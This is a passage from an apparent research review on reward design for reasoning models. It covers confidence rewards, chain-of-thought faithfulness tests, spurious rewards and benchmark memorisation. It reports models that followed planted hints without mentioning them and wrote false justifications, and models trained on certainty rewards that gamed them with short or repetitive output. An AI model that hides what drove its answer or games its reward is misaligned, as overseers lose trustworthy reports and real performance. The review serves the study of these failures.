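Gai and colleagues found that plain GRPO often left models more prematurely confident on hard problems than on easy ones, even though a snap answer to a hard problem is likely to be wrong. They attribute this to two factors.

Reasoning utility is how much more accurate a model is when its confidence builds gradually than when it commits early. To estimate it, the team rewarded one model for gradual confidence and another for early commitment during training, then compared their accuracy. Reasoning accessibility is how readily the model, near the start of training, produces chains of thought in which its confidence builds gradually.

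On four versions of Countdown, utility and accessibility each mattered when the other was about equal. As problems got harder, utility rose at first and then fell, because a model that fails with or without reasoning gains nothing from it. Accessibility only declined, and on very hard problems the model seldom produces a useful gradual chain, so training has little to reinforce. Ran-Milo and colleagues described the same obstacle in theory, where a flawless walk along a long chain earns a positive advantage but almost never occurs.

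Yu and colleagues' results fit this account. When reasoning had little causal importance on a task before RLVR, it tended to have little afterward. A few dozen example reasoning chains changed this outcome by making useful reasoning accessible, without changing the reward.

Gai and colleagues also found that larger Qwen3 models were more often prematurely confident on chemistry questions, even before reinforcement learning. They treat this as a weakness, but a simpler explanation for some of it is that larger models know more chemistry and need fewer steps.

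### PACR: rewarding each step that helps

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, also reward growing confidence in the reference answer, but step by step. They split the reasoning at line breaks and sentence ends, and define the gain from step $k$ as

$$C_k = \log p(a^* \mid \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } k) - \log p(a^* \mid \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } k-1)$$

In one example, a model solving a cubic equation used a formula for the sum of the roots. That step had a gain of 4.83, which means it made the correct answer about 125 times more likely. The routine algebra around it had much smaller gains.

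The sparse version of PACR adds the share of steps with a positive gain in confidence to the outcome reward. The dense version credits each step with its own gain and the gains of later steps, rescaled so that the credit is never negative. The choice affects how recalled answers are rewarded. In the opening table, confidence rises at every reading in both responses, so the sparse version would give both the maximum bonus. The dense version also uses the size of the gains, which total 1.37 for the derivation and 0.05 for the recalled answer.

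Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5 divide correct responses into coherent and spurious ones to check whether the signal reflects sound reasoning. The coherent responses had a higher share of steps that raised confidence.

Yoon and colleagues also prove that a step sampled from the model after it has been given the correct answer does not, on average, lower the model's confidence in that answer, because the expected gain equals a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be negative. They assume that a capable model given the answer will write sound steps towards it. But a model that knows the answer can also invent a justification, and the theorem applies equally to that, so it doesn't show that steps which raise confidence are sound.

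On five mathematics benchmarks, the dense version of PACR raised average accuracy by 2.5 to 3.0 points over an outcome reward for three Qwen models, and the sparse version raised it by 0.7 to 1.4. Much of the gain came from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, which account for 2.7 of the 3.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. Yoon and colleagues didn't grade the reasoning after training, so the evidence that PACR improves reasoning is weaker than the evidence that progressive confidence shaping does.

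### What a confidence curve can't distinguish

A late rise in confidence may not come from reasoning. Suppose confidence in A stays at 0.25 through some vague working, then jumps to 0.98 at the last reading, when the response ends "so it must be A". The table below compares this guess with three other responses that choose A. The figures are invented, and the last two columns assume that the verifier and grader make no mistakes.

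| Response | Causal importance | Bonus from shaping ($\eta = 1$) | Sufficient? | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 0.23 | 0.570 | Yes | Yes |
| Known answer, sound explanation | below 0.01 | 0.035 | Yes | Yes |
| False exponent rule | 0.23 | 0.570 | Yes | No |
| Vague working, guess at the end | 0.40 | 0.365 | No | No |

The guess scores highest on causal importance, because its answer depends entirely on the last sentence. It fails the sufficiency test, because nothing leads to A once the program deletes the letter. The false rule passes both tests, because its answer follows from the working.

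A low score on a truncation test may mean only that the question was too easy to need reasoning, so these tests are most informative on questions that the model can't answer directly.

### Planted hints

Another test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%.

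Anthropic also trained Claude with outcome rewards on hard mathematics and coding problems, to test whether it would mention hints more often. The rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong options that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases. Many wrote false arguments for the wrong option instead.

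Models released in 2026 still follow planted hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. Comparing them with older models is difficult because the developers of many of the newest ones show only a summary of the chain of thought, which may leave out any mention of the hint. The rates at which models mention hints also vary with the method used to classify their responses, so *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) argues that single figures such as R1's 39% don't measure an objective property of a model.

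A chain of thought that omits a hint may still have determined the answer. The hint might lead the model to generate more arguments for C, and those arguments could then lead it to answer C. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) reports evidence that hints a model never mentioned could still change its answer by changing its chain of thought. In some models, more than half of the chains that had failed the hint test counted as faithful on other tests. Models also mentioned hints more often when they were allowed more computation to answer, up to 90% of the time in some settings. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* likewise argues that such chains are often more than after-the-fact justifications.

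The hint test checks whether the chain of thought includes everything that influenced the answer. This is a stricter requirement than that the answer depend on the chain of thought. Anthropic also says its questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought. Progressive confidence shaping raised the rate of mentioning misleading hints, but only from 15.2% to 22.2% on AIME problems and from 5.4% to 8.2% on a set of word problems.

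### Editing the reasoning

If an answer depends on the working, we might expect a mistake inserted into the working to change it. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They used nine open-weight models and 600 mathematics problems that all nine could solve. They interrupted each chain of thought at five points and made one of seven changes, including a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued from the altered text eight times for each change.

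In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in a majority of attempts. Their continuations suggest that they did so by reading the inserted text and correcting for it, not by ignoring their working. After a passage about slavery and the US Constitution, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to it. After a false claim about multiplying by 9, it disputed the claim and set up the correct equation. Expressions of doubt became much more common just after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. The corrections often made the response much longer.

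Paraphrasing the reasoning did more damage than any other change, even though it kept the meaning. It removed phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", the models continued in the more assertive style, and accuracy dropped. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased only the first tenth of the reasoning, four of five models wrote chains about 60% shorter. The answer therefore depends partly on whether the wording of the chain keeps the model checking its work, as well as on the logic of the steps.

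Models might also behave differently if they could tell that someone had edited their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that recent reasoning models are only slightly able to detect such edits, and are no better at it with their own chains of thought than with those of other models. Detection is therefore unlikely to explain much of the recovery.

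Results from editing a finished chain of reasoning are harder to interpret. *The Last Word Often Wins* reports that a model given a completed chain tends to copy its stated answer without retracing the steps. If the chain ends with "so the answer is 18", an error planted earlier may not change the model's answer. The same models needed their intermediate steps when they generated the reasoning themselves, so a test on finished chains can wrongly suggest that a model doesn't use its reasoning.

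### Why these results look worse than those from graded reasoning

Wen and colleagues found that RLVR made sound reasoning more common, while Yu and colleagues found that it often made reasoning less important to the answer. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Wen and colleagues used competition mathematics problems, which few models can answer without working them out. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest level of the MATH problems, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%.

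The models and the scoring also differ. Yu and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and allowed at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning, while Wen and colleagues studied a 32-billion-parameter model. CoT-Pass@K gives full credit if one of many attempts contains a sound chain, but causal importance is averaged over all responses, including those in which the model barely reasoned.

The two kinds of test often give conflicting results on the same responses. In the CSQA comparison, the grader found no flaw in 87.5% of the correct answers with premature confidence. A graded study would count most of those chains as sound reasoning, while a truncation test would count them as unused reasoning. The conflict is reversed on GPQA, where more than half of the correct answers with gradually rising confidence contained a flaw.

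## Tests that separate reasoning from memorised answers

A truncation test can show that a model settled on its answer early, but not whether it remembered the answer or worked it out quickly. The distinction matters because most RLVR studies report scores on public benchmarks, whose questions and answers have been online for years. A 2025 experiment with deliberately useless rewards showed how misleading those scores can be.

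### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, varying only the rule that scored each response 1 or 0. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the reference answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
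| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 | – |
| Incorrect answer | Matching a common answer known to be wrong | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Format | Putting any answer in a box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

On MATH-500, rewarding responses at random produced nearly three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, even though random rewards carry no information about mathematics. Rewarding incorrect answers produced a larger gain than random rewards. Shao and colleagues suggest that this was because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them was largely sound, and because a response also had to state a readable answer to earn the reward.

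The gains mostly failed to transfer to other model families. Among eight other models, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when rewarded for incorrect answers, but the Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the useless rewards. The OLMo 2 models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. The gains also shrank on questions newer than the models. On AIME 2025, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

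Part of the MATH-500 gain comes from a low starting score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested the same untrained model with and without its official chat template, the standard text that marks where a user's question begins and ends. It scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it. Training with random rewards had raised the score to 70.8%, so it may have done little more than undo the harm from the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise this objection against several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that training which improves reasoning should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training.

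### How a coin toss can change a model

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so when rewards are random, the expected advantage of every response is zero. If most of the rewarded responses happen to be right, most of the penalised ones are right too, so this doesn't explain why random rewards work.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's clipping rule. With a typical limit of 20%, rewarded responses can no longer raise a token's probability once it exceeds 120% of its starting value, and penalised responses can no longer lower it once it falls below 80%. Under random rewards, upward and downward updates cancel out between these limits. Outside them, only updates that move the probability back towards its starting value remain.

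Wu and colleagues show why clipping favours tokens that are already likely. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to pass 1.02 to cross its upper limit, which is impossible, so it can receive a net push upward but never downward. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either, so it can be pushed both ways. Random rewards therefore strengthen the model's existing habits. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer raised accuracy reliably, and runs with different random seeds got better or worse by chance.

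Before training, this model wrote a Python program in 65% of its MATH-500 answers and then predicted the output, since it had no way to run code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If each type of answer had kept its accuracy, this change alone would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, roughly half the actual gain.

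The change didn't require training. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained Qwen model begin every answer with a line announcing a Python solution, its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. This partly explains why the same reward can help one model family and harm another, but it doesn't show whether Qwen calculated or remembered the answers it gave after writing programs.

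### Finishing questions from memory

Wu and colleagues tested for memorisation by hiding the end of each question. They gave the model only the first 40%, 60% or 80% of the text, let it continue, and measured how often it reproduced the missing words exactly and how often its continuation contained the correct answer to the original question.

One MATH-500 question asks, "For how many positive integers $n > 1$ is it true that $2^{24}$ is ..." Given only the words up to the first "is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, including the number $2^{24}$, then reasoned to the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question, about divisors. The opening words don't determine the number $2^{24}$, so Qwen had almost certainly seen the question before.

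The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it saw 60% of each question, along with its accuracy on complete questions. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Completed the question exactly | Correct answer from 60% | Correct answer from the whole question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 72.2 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 43.4 | 53.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
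| Minerva | 0.4 | 2.9 | 14.7 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

On AIME 2024, hiding 40% or 60% of each question's text didn't lower the model's accuracy. On AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, which are both newer than the model, the model never completed a question when given 60% of its text.

Exact completion is stronger evidence of memorisation than a correct answer to an incomplete question, because a model can sometimes reach the right answer by luck or by guessing what is missing. Llama-3.1-8B isn't a useful comparison because it scored only 1.6% on MATH-500 even with the full questions, and 2.4% with 60% of the text. Its instruction-trained version scored 43.6% with the full questions and still scored 15.0% with 60% of the text.

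A low completion rate doesn't prove that a model is free of contamination. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of the questions, while Qwen3-8B, which was produced by training that model further, completed 5.8%. The further training presumably made the model less likely to continue a question instead of answering it, without removing what it had learned from the original text.

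A model that has seen a question may also have seen a worked solution. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's continuations often contained coherent reasoning, sometimes with valid Python code. A grader could decide that this reasoning is sound even if the model reproduced much of it from memory.

### Arithmetic problems with no answers to remember

To remove contamination, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of those numbers. Their dataset, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

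$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 \approx 8586.000365$$

An exact match with so many decimal places would almost never occur, so the reward for correctness gives partial credit. If $a$ is the model's answer and $b$ the reference answer, it is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. This reward can also be generous to bad working. In the example, a model that ignored the entire middle term would answer 8586 and earn 0.9998.

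The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, keeping 300 of each for testing:

| Reward in training | Result on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Correct | Steady improvement, beyond the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model |
| Random | Unstable, with little or no gain |
| Common wrong answer | Unstable, with little or no gain |
| Inverted, so that worse answers earn more | Rapid collapse |

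The small gains from useless rewards, which Wu and colleagues attribute to better formatting, faded as the problems grew from five steps to ten. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved only with correct rewards, but it never passed the best of its 16 original attempts.

These results show that a correct reward can improve performance when the model has no answer to recall. They are weaker evidence that memory caused the MATH-500 gains, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways. Competition problems often allow several methods, and a random reward might make a good method more common. RandomCalculation leaves little choice of method, and most of its difficulty is in doing each operation accurately. The small gains on AIME 2025 are a closer comparison because it is also competition mathematics, but it has only 30 problems.

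### Whether contamination explains everything

*Checking the Checkers* lists three possible explanations for the gains from random rewards: clipping that amplifies useful habits, contamination, and the strength of the model. It leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. More than one explanation could be correct, since clipping could amplify a habit of recalling answers as well as a habit of writing code.

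*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how concentrated a model's probabilities are. It also notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from MATH, whose training and validation questions closely resemble each other.

A newer paper, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), makes contamination less convincing as the only explanation. The researchers trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on "questions" made of randomly chosen tokens. When these tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

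The model could not have learned any mathematics from the reward or the training questions, so it must already have had the ability, which could have been to reason, to follow the required format or to remember answers. But OLMo 2 was one of the families that had not benefited from useless rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Whether a model responds to random rewards therefore depends on the prompt and the stage of its earlier training as well as its family.

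### Looking for recall inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, 2026) looked for signs of memorisation inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training it with incorrect rewards. They first measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell during training, but the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose because the model got worse at predicting the text that led to the answer.

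Both measures rose in Llama and OLMo 2. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's answer perplexity stayed high. This is what we would expect if Qwen had been recalling memorised answers, since learning to reason better should also make answers to new problems more predictable.

Yan and colleagues then used path patching to find where the trained model differed. They ran the untrained model on a question but replaced part of its internal activity with the trained model's. If the untrained model then gives the right answer, that part carries information that matters for the answer. They tested each layer's attention and feed-forward block separately. Researchers think the feed-forward blocks store much of a transformer's knowledge.

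Overwriting the feed-forward blocks restored far more correct answers than overwriting attention. The effect stayed strong up to layer 20 of 28 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a stored answer and that layers 21 and 22 adapt the model's internal state to use it. Path patching alone doesn't isolate layers 18 to 20, because earlier layers also had a strong effect. In another analysis, however, the internal states for questions labelled as memorised diverged fastest from those for other questions in layers 18 to 20.

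As a further check, the team restored the original feed-forward weights in some layers of the trained model. The table shows accuracy on questions they had labelled as memorised.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |
| Untrained | 78% | 50% |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 to their untrained weights removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added on MATH-500, and 16 of the 38 on Minerva. These layers account for only part of the gain. When the team kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22, the model scored 46% on Minerva, lower than the untrained model.

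The label "memorised" is also uncertain. Yan and colleagues applied it to questions that the model got wrong before the useless training and right afterwards, but better formatting could produce the same change. The untrained model scored 78% on MATH-500, so it could often answer questions that were chosen because it had failed them. Wu and colleagues had found that the model could complete almost no Minerva questions from memory, so the case for contamination is weaker there than on MATH-500.

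### Turning recall up and down

Yan and colleagues also tried to control recall directly. Within a layer, they selected ten highly active neurons linked to the correct answer, then multiplied their activity by a fixed factor while the model worked. At layer 18, strengthening these neurons raised accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 4.4 points, and weakening them lowered it by 3.8. Neither change had a consistent effect on LiveMathBench.

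A more selective version used a probe to flag questions likely to involve recall and weakened the relevant neurons only for those questions. The team tested it on newer benchmarks and on 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer during the useless training.

| Questions | Flagged | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, newly correct | 79 of 128 | 100% | 85.2% |
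| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30% | 30% |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21% | 21% |
| OlymMATH, easy | 0 of 100 | 7% | 7% |
| OmniMATH sample | 3 of 100 | 36% | 35% |

When the neurons were weakened, the model lost 19 of the 128 newly correct answers. This is good evidence that some of the gains depended on these neurons and that weakening them doesn't simply damage mathematical ability. But the other 109 answers stayed correct, so most of the gain came from other causes or from recall that this intervention couldn't block.

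Useless rewards also slightly improved accuracy on LiveMathBench. The same questions improved whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random, and the model became no better at completing questions from partial text. Yan and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to better formatting and to abilities the model already had. Without LiveMathBench as a control, they could have mistaken every change from a wrong answer to a right one for recall.

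The mechanism is less clear in other models. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B depended heavily on the same layers, and restoring them cut its accuracy on 38 questions from 39.5% to 2.6%. Qwen3-8B showed some of the same internal changes, but path patching didn't reveal the pattern found in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### What carries over to training with correct rewards

Yan and colleagues studied recall in models trained with useless rewards, so their results don't show how much training with correct rewards relies on the same layers. Correct rewards could also strengthen recall, as in the earlier three-strategy example.

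Other results suggest that correct rewards do more than help models recall memorised answers. They improved performance on generated arithmetic problems and had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, where Wen and colleagues also found that reasoning was sound more often after training. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards first increased Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of Python, then reduced it as the model got better at solving problems in words. When they withheld the reward from any response containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but correct rewards still helped.

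The gap between correct and random rewards on MATH-500 is 7.7 points (29.1 minus 21.4), but it isn't a reliable measure of the part due to reasoning. It could be too high if correct rewards strengthen recall more than random ones do, or too low if correct rewards replace recalled answers with reasoned ones without changing the score.

Contamination affects much of the evidence about confidence rewards as well. RLPR, for instance, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, but Wu and colleagues found that this model could complete 21.2% of the benchmark's questions when given the first 60% of each one. Comparing two rewards on the same model is safer than comparing scores before and after training, because both copies start with the same memorised material. The comparison can still mislead if one reward favours recall, and weighting correct answers by confidence can do this.

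### What a convincing test needs

Problems written after a model's training data ended rule out recall of the exact question and answer, but later models may have trained on them. AIME 2025 is a fair test for Qwen2.5 but not for a model whose training data runs into 2026. New contests also have few problems, so a single AIME answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. Generated problems avoid both limits but cover a narrower range of skills.

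Changing the numbers in a question can expose a memorised answer. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in common benchmark questions. This is evidence that the model was not just recalling answers, even on benchmarks it had seen. But when they retold the questions as different stories, the model stopped writing code, so the wording affected which method it used.

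A model can also memorise a method, which changing the numbers may not reveal. In the remainder example, a model might remember to reduce the exponent of 7 by multiples of 4. This works for every exponent when the divisor is 5. If the divisor becomes 9, the remainders repeat every three powers, so $7^{100}$ leaves 7, but the memorised method reduces the exponent to 0 and gives 1. A good set of altered questions should therefore include some that require a different method, as well as some with only new numbers.

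Researchers need a **comparison with random rewards** to tell how much of a gain came from the information in their own reward. The *Spurious Rewards* paper now recommends such comparisons as a standard control. A single random run isn't enough, because its result can depend on the seed and the clipping rule. Researchers should also measure the starting score with the best available prompt, or a change in formatting will look like a gain in reasoning.

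Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. The review recommends testing more than one model family, adding random and format rewards for comparison, using benchmarks newer than the model, and checking directly for contamination. The contamination check matters even with several families, because they may have learned from the same websites.

A study that meets all these conditions could still count lucky answers as successes, so graders would also need to read the working on the new problems.

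### New contest problems and open problems

Major competitions provide new problems written by experts. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts that several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Lean FRO, which develops the proof-checking language Lean, reports that the AxiomProver system solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a contest for university students, during the competition. Recall of published solutions can't explain these results, although contest problems often combine familiar techniques.

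Open research problems are a stronger test, because they have no known solution that could appear in the training data. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, after working with the company's internal Claude models. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, so a computer can check every step.

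The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the statement in the library.
4. Several independently written checkers accepted every step.

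The first and third checks matter because Lean establishes only that a proof matches its formal statement, so a valid proof could still prove the wrong thing if the statement were subtly wrong. A proof could also assume what it should prove. To rule this out, Sutherland (2026) checked in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

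This proof could not have been guessed the way a multiple-choice answer can, because the working is itself the answer and the checkers would reject a missing or false step. The models or Alpöge may still have followed many wrong leads before finding the proof, and the final version provides little evidence of how often the models reason soundly.

The Riemann hypothesis was one case among many. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

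A problem listed as open may already have been solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website listing the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some had been solved years earlier. A model could have recalled those earlier solutions. This is much less likely for the most famous problems, because mathematicians would have noticed an existing proof.

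These proofs show that the models didn't just recall known solutions, but they don't show which training reward produced the ability. Developers train their strongest models in several stages, on text, human feedback and many kinds of tasks, and people often guide the models during research. Nobody has published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on a different reward. A developer could run one by giving both models the same open problems, the same computing time and no human help, then counting the proofs that Lean accepts.

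## How a reward for confidence can be gamed

Training can raise a reward without improving the quality that its designers wanted to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming, and it doesn't require the model to intend anything. If the model occasionally produces a response that scores higher than its quality warrants, training makes such responses more common.

A reward for confidence is easy to game because the model itself produces the confidence. Most of the confidence rewards described so far also use a reference answer, which limits how much a model can game them. Label-free confidence rewards use no reference answer, so developers can train on any question, including ones nobody has answered.

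### Rewards for certainty alone

In the formulas below, $\pi_t$ is the model's probability distribution over possible tokens at position $t$, $y_t$ is the token it chose, and $n$ is the length of the response. $U$ gives every token the same probability, KL measures how far apart two distributions are, and $H$ is entropy.

| Reward | What raises it | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Token distributions far from uniform | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \text{KL}(U \parallel \pi_t)$ |
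| Negative entropy | Token distributions with little spread | $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ |
| Sequence probability | A response that is likely as a whole | $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$ |
| Majority vote | Agreement with the most common sampled answer | 1 for a match, otherwise 0 |

Early results looked good. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as its only reward. It matched GRPO with reference answers in mathematics and sometimes transferred better to other tasks, such as programming. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues used negative entropy as the reward. For comparison, they also trained with a majority-vote reward and with a reward for correct formatting alone. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in per cent.

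| Benchmark | Before | Format only | Negative entropy | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 | 92.9 |
| AMC | 42.3 | 45.8 | 50.1 | 52.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.0 | 13.9 | 27.0 | 17.2 |
| GPQA | 34.2 | 35.7 | 36.8 | 36.1 |

On GSM8K, better formatting can explain the whole gain. The entropy reward added more on the AMC and AIME contests, although its AIME lead over majority voting is only about three problems. For every benchmark except GSM8K, the team trained on the test questions without their answers, so those scores show how well a model adapts to a particular test.

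### A right majority and a wrong one

Of the eight responses to the remainder question, three chose A, four chose B and one chose C, so a majority vote treats B as correct. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each B response gets an advantage of +1. Every other response gets −1, including the sound derivation, which an outcome reward would have given +1.29.

Suppose that on another question, five of the eight responses give the correct answer and three give a wrong one. The vote agrees with the reference answer, so both rewards give each correct response an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong response an advantage of −1.29.

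He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens when such training continues. (A different He led *Beyond Correctness*.) If a share $p$ of responses gives the majority answer, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the earlier model, the best achievable share for a fixed vote is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

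This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. A real update multiplies them by less. In the next table, we assume that each round of training doubles the odds.

| Share of responses | Start | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right majority: correct answer | 0.625 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Wrong majority: correct answer | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Wrong majority: B | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

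The reward rises on both questions, so we can't tell from it that accuracy is falling on one of them. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same and its share keeps growing, the model ends up always giving the answer it favoured at the start. They extend the analysis to the certainty rewards, which favour the responses the model was already surest of.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with a reward for certainty. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. On the other three, the model's most likely answer switched between right and wrong.

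### How training on wrong answers can still help

Training on one question also affects others. When He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems where its most certain responses were mostly wrong, it learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. *TTRL* (2025), which introduced majority-vote training on unlabelled test questions, likewise reports that a model can end up more accurate than its initial majority vote.

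Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. All questions share the model's parameters, and in a batch of practical size, each question contributes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Errors from different wrong labels therefore cancel out unless they push the parameters in a common direction.

To test this, the team corrupted true labels in two ways and compared the resulting updates with the update from intact labels. A cosine of 1 means two updates point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect responses right reduced it to 0.29. With about 30% flipped by that rule, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly against the correct direction.

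Majority-vote errors behaved like the random flips. In a training run on Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would produce. Memorization may have helped, since Wu and colleagues found that another Qwen3 base model could complete many questions from this benchmark. Training on reference answers worked better, raising majority-vote accuracy on the whole benchmark from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% when the model trained on its own votes.

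When each question is treated separately, label-free training can therefore only amplify the model's most common answer. Across many questions, it can spread good habits from questions where the majority answer is right to those where it is wrong, but it can also spread bad habits. If a model applies the false exponent rule to a family of questions, its wrong votes push training in the same direction, and a larger batch won't cancel them.

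### Five rewards that rise and then fall

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with each of five label-free rewards: the four in the first table and the average log-probability of the response's tokens. Early on, majority voting matched or beat training with reference answers on three contest benchmarks. Later, its reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

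Performance also rose and then fell with the other rewards. The team varied the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of samples, but performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable settings combined, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. Each reward's formula explains how it failed.

**Very short answers.** Sequence probability is the product of all the token probabilities. Every extra token lowers it, so the model learned to write very little.

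**Repetition.** He and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens would probably remove the bias towards short answers. But in training, the two rewards that average entropy or log-probability had the opposite problem and led to repetitive text, because a model can improve an average by adding predictable tokens. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5. Adding 300 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.02 each lowers the average to 0.14 without improving the solution.

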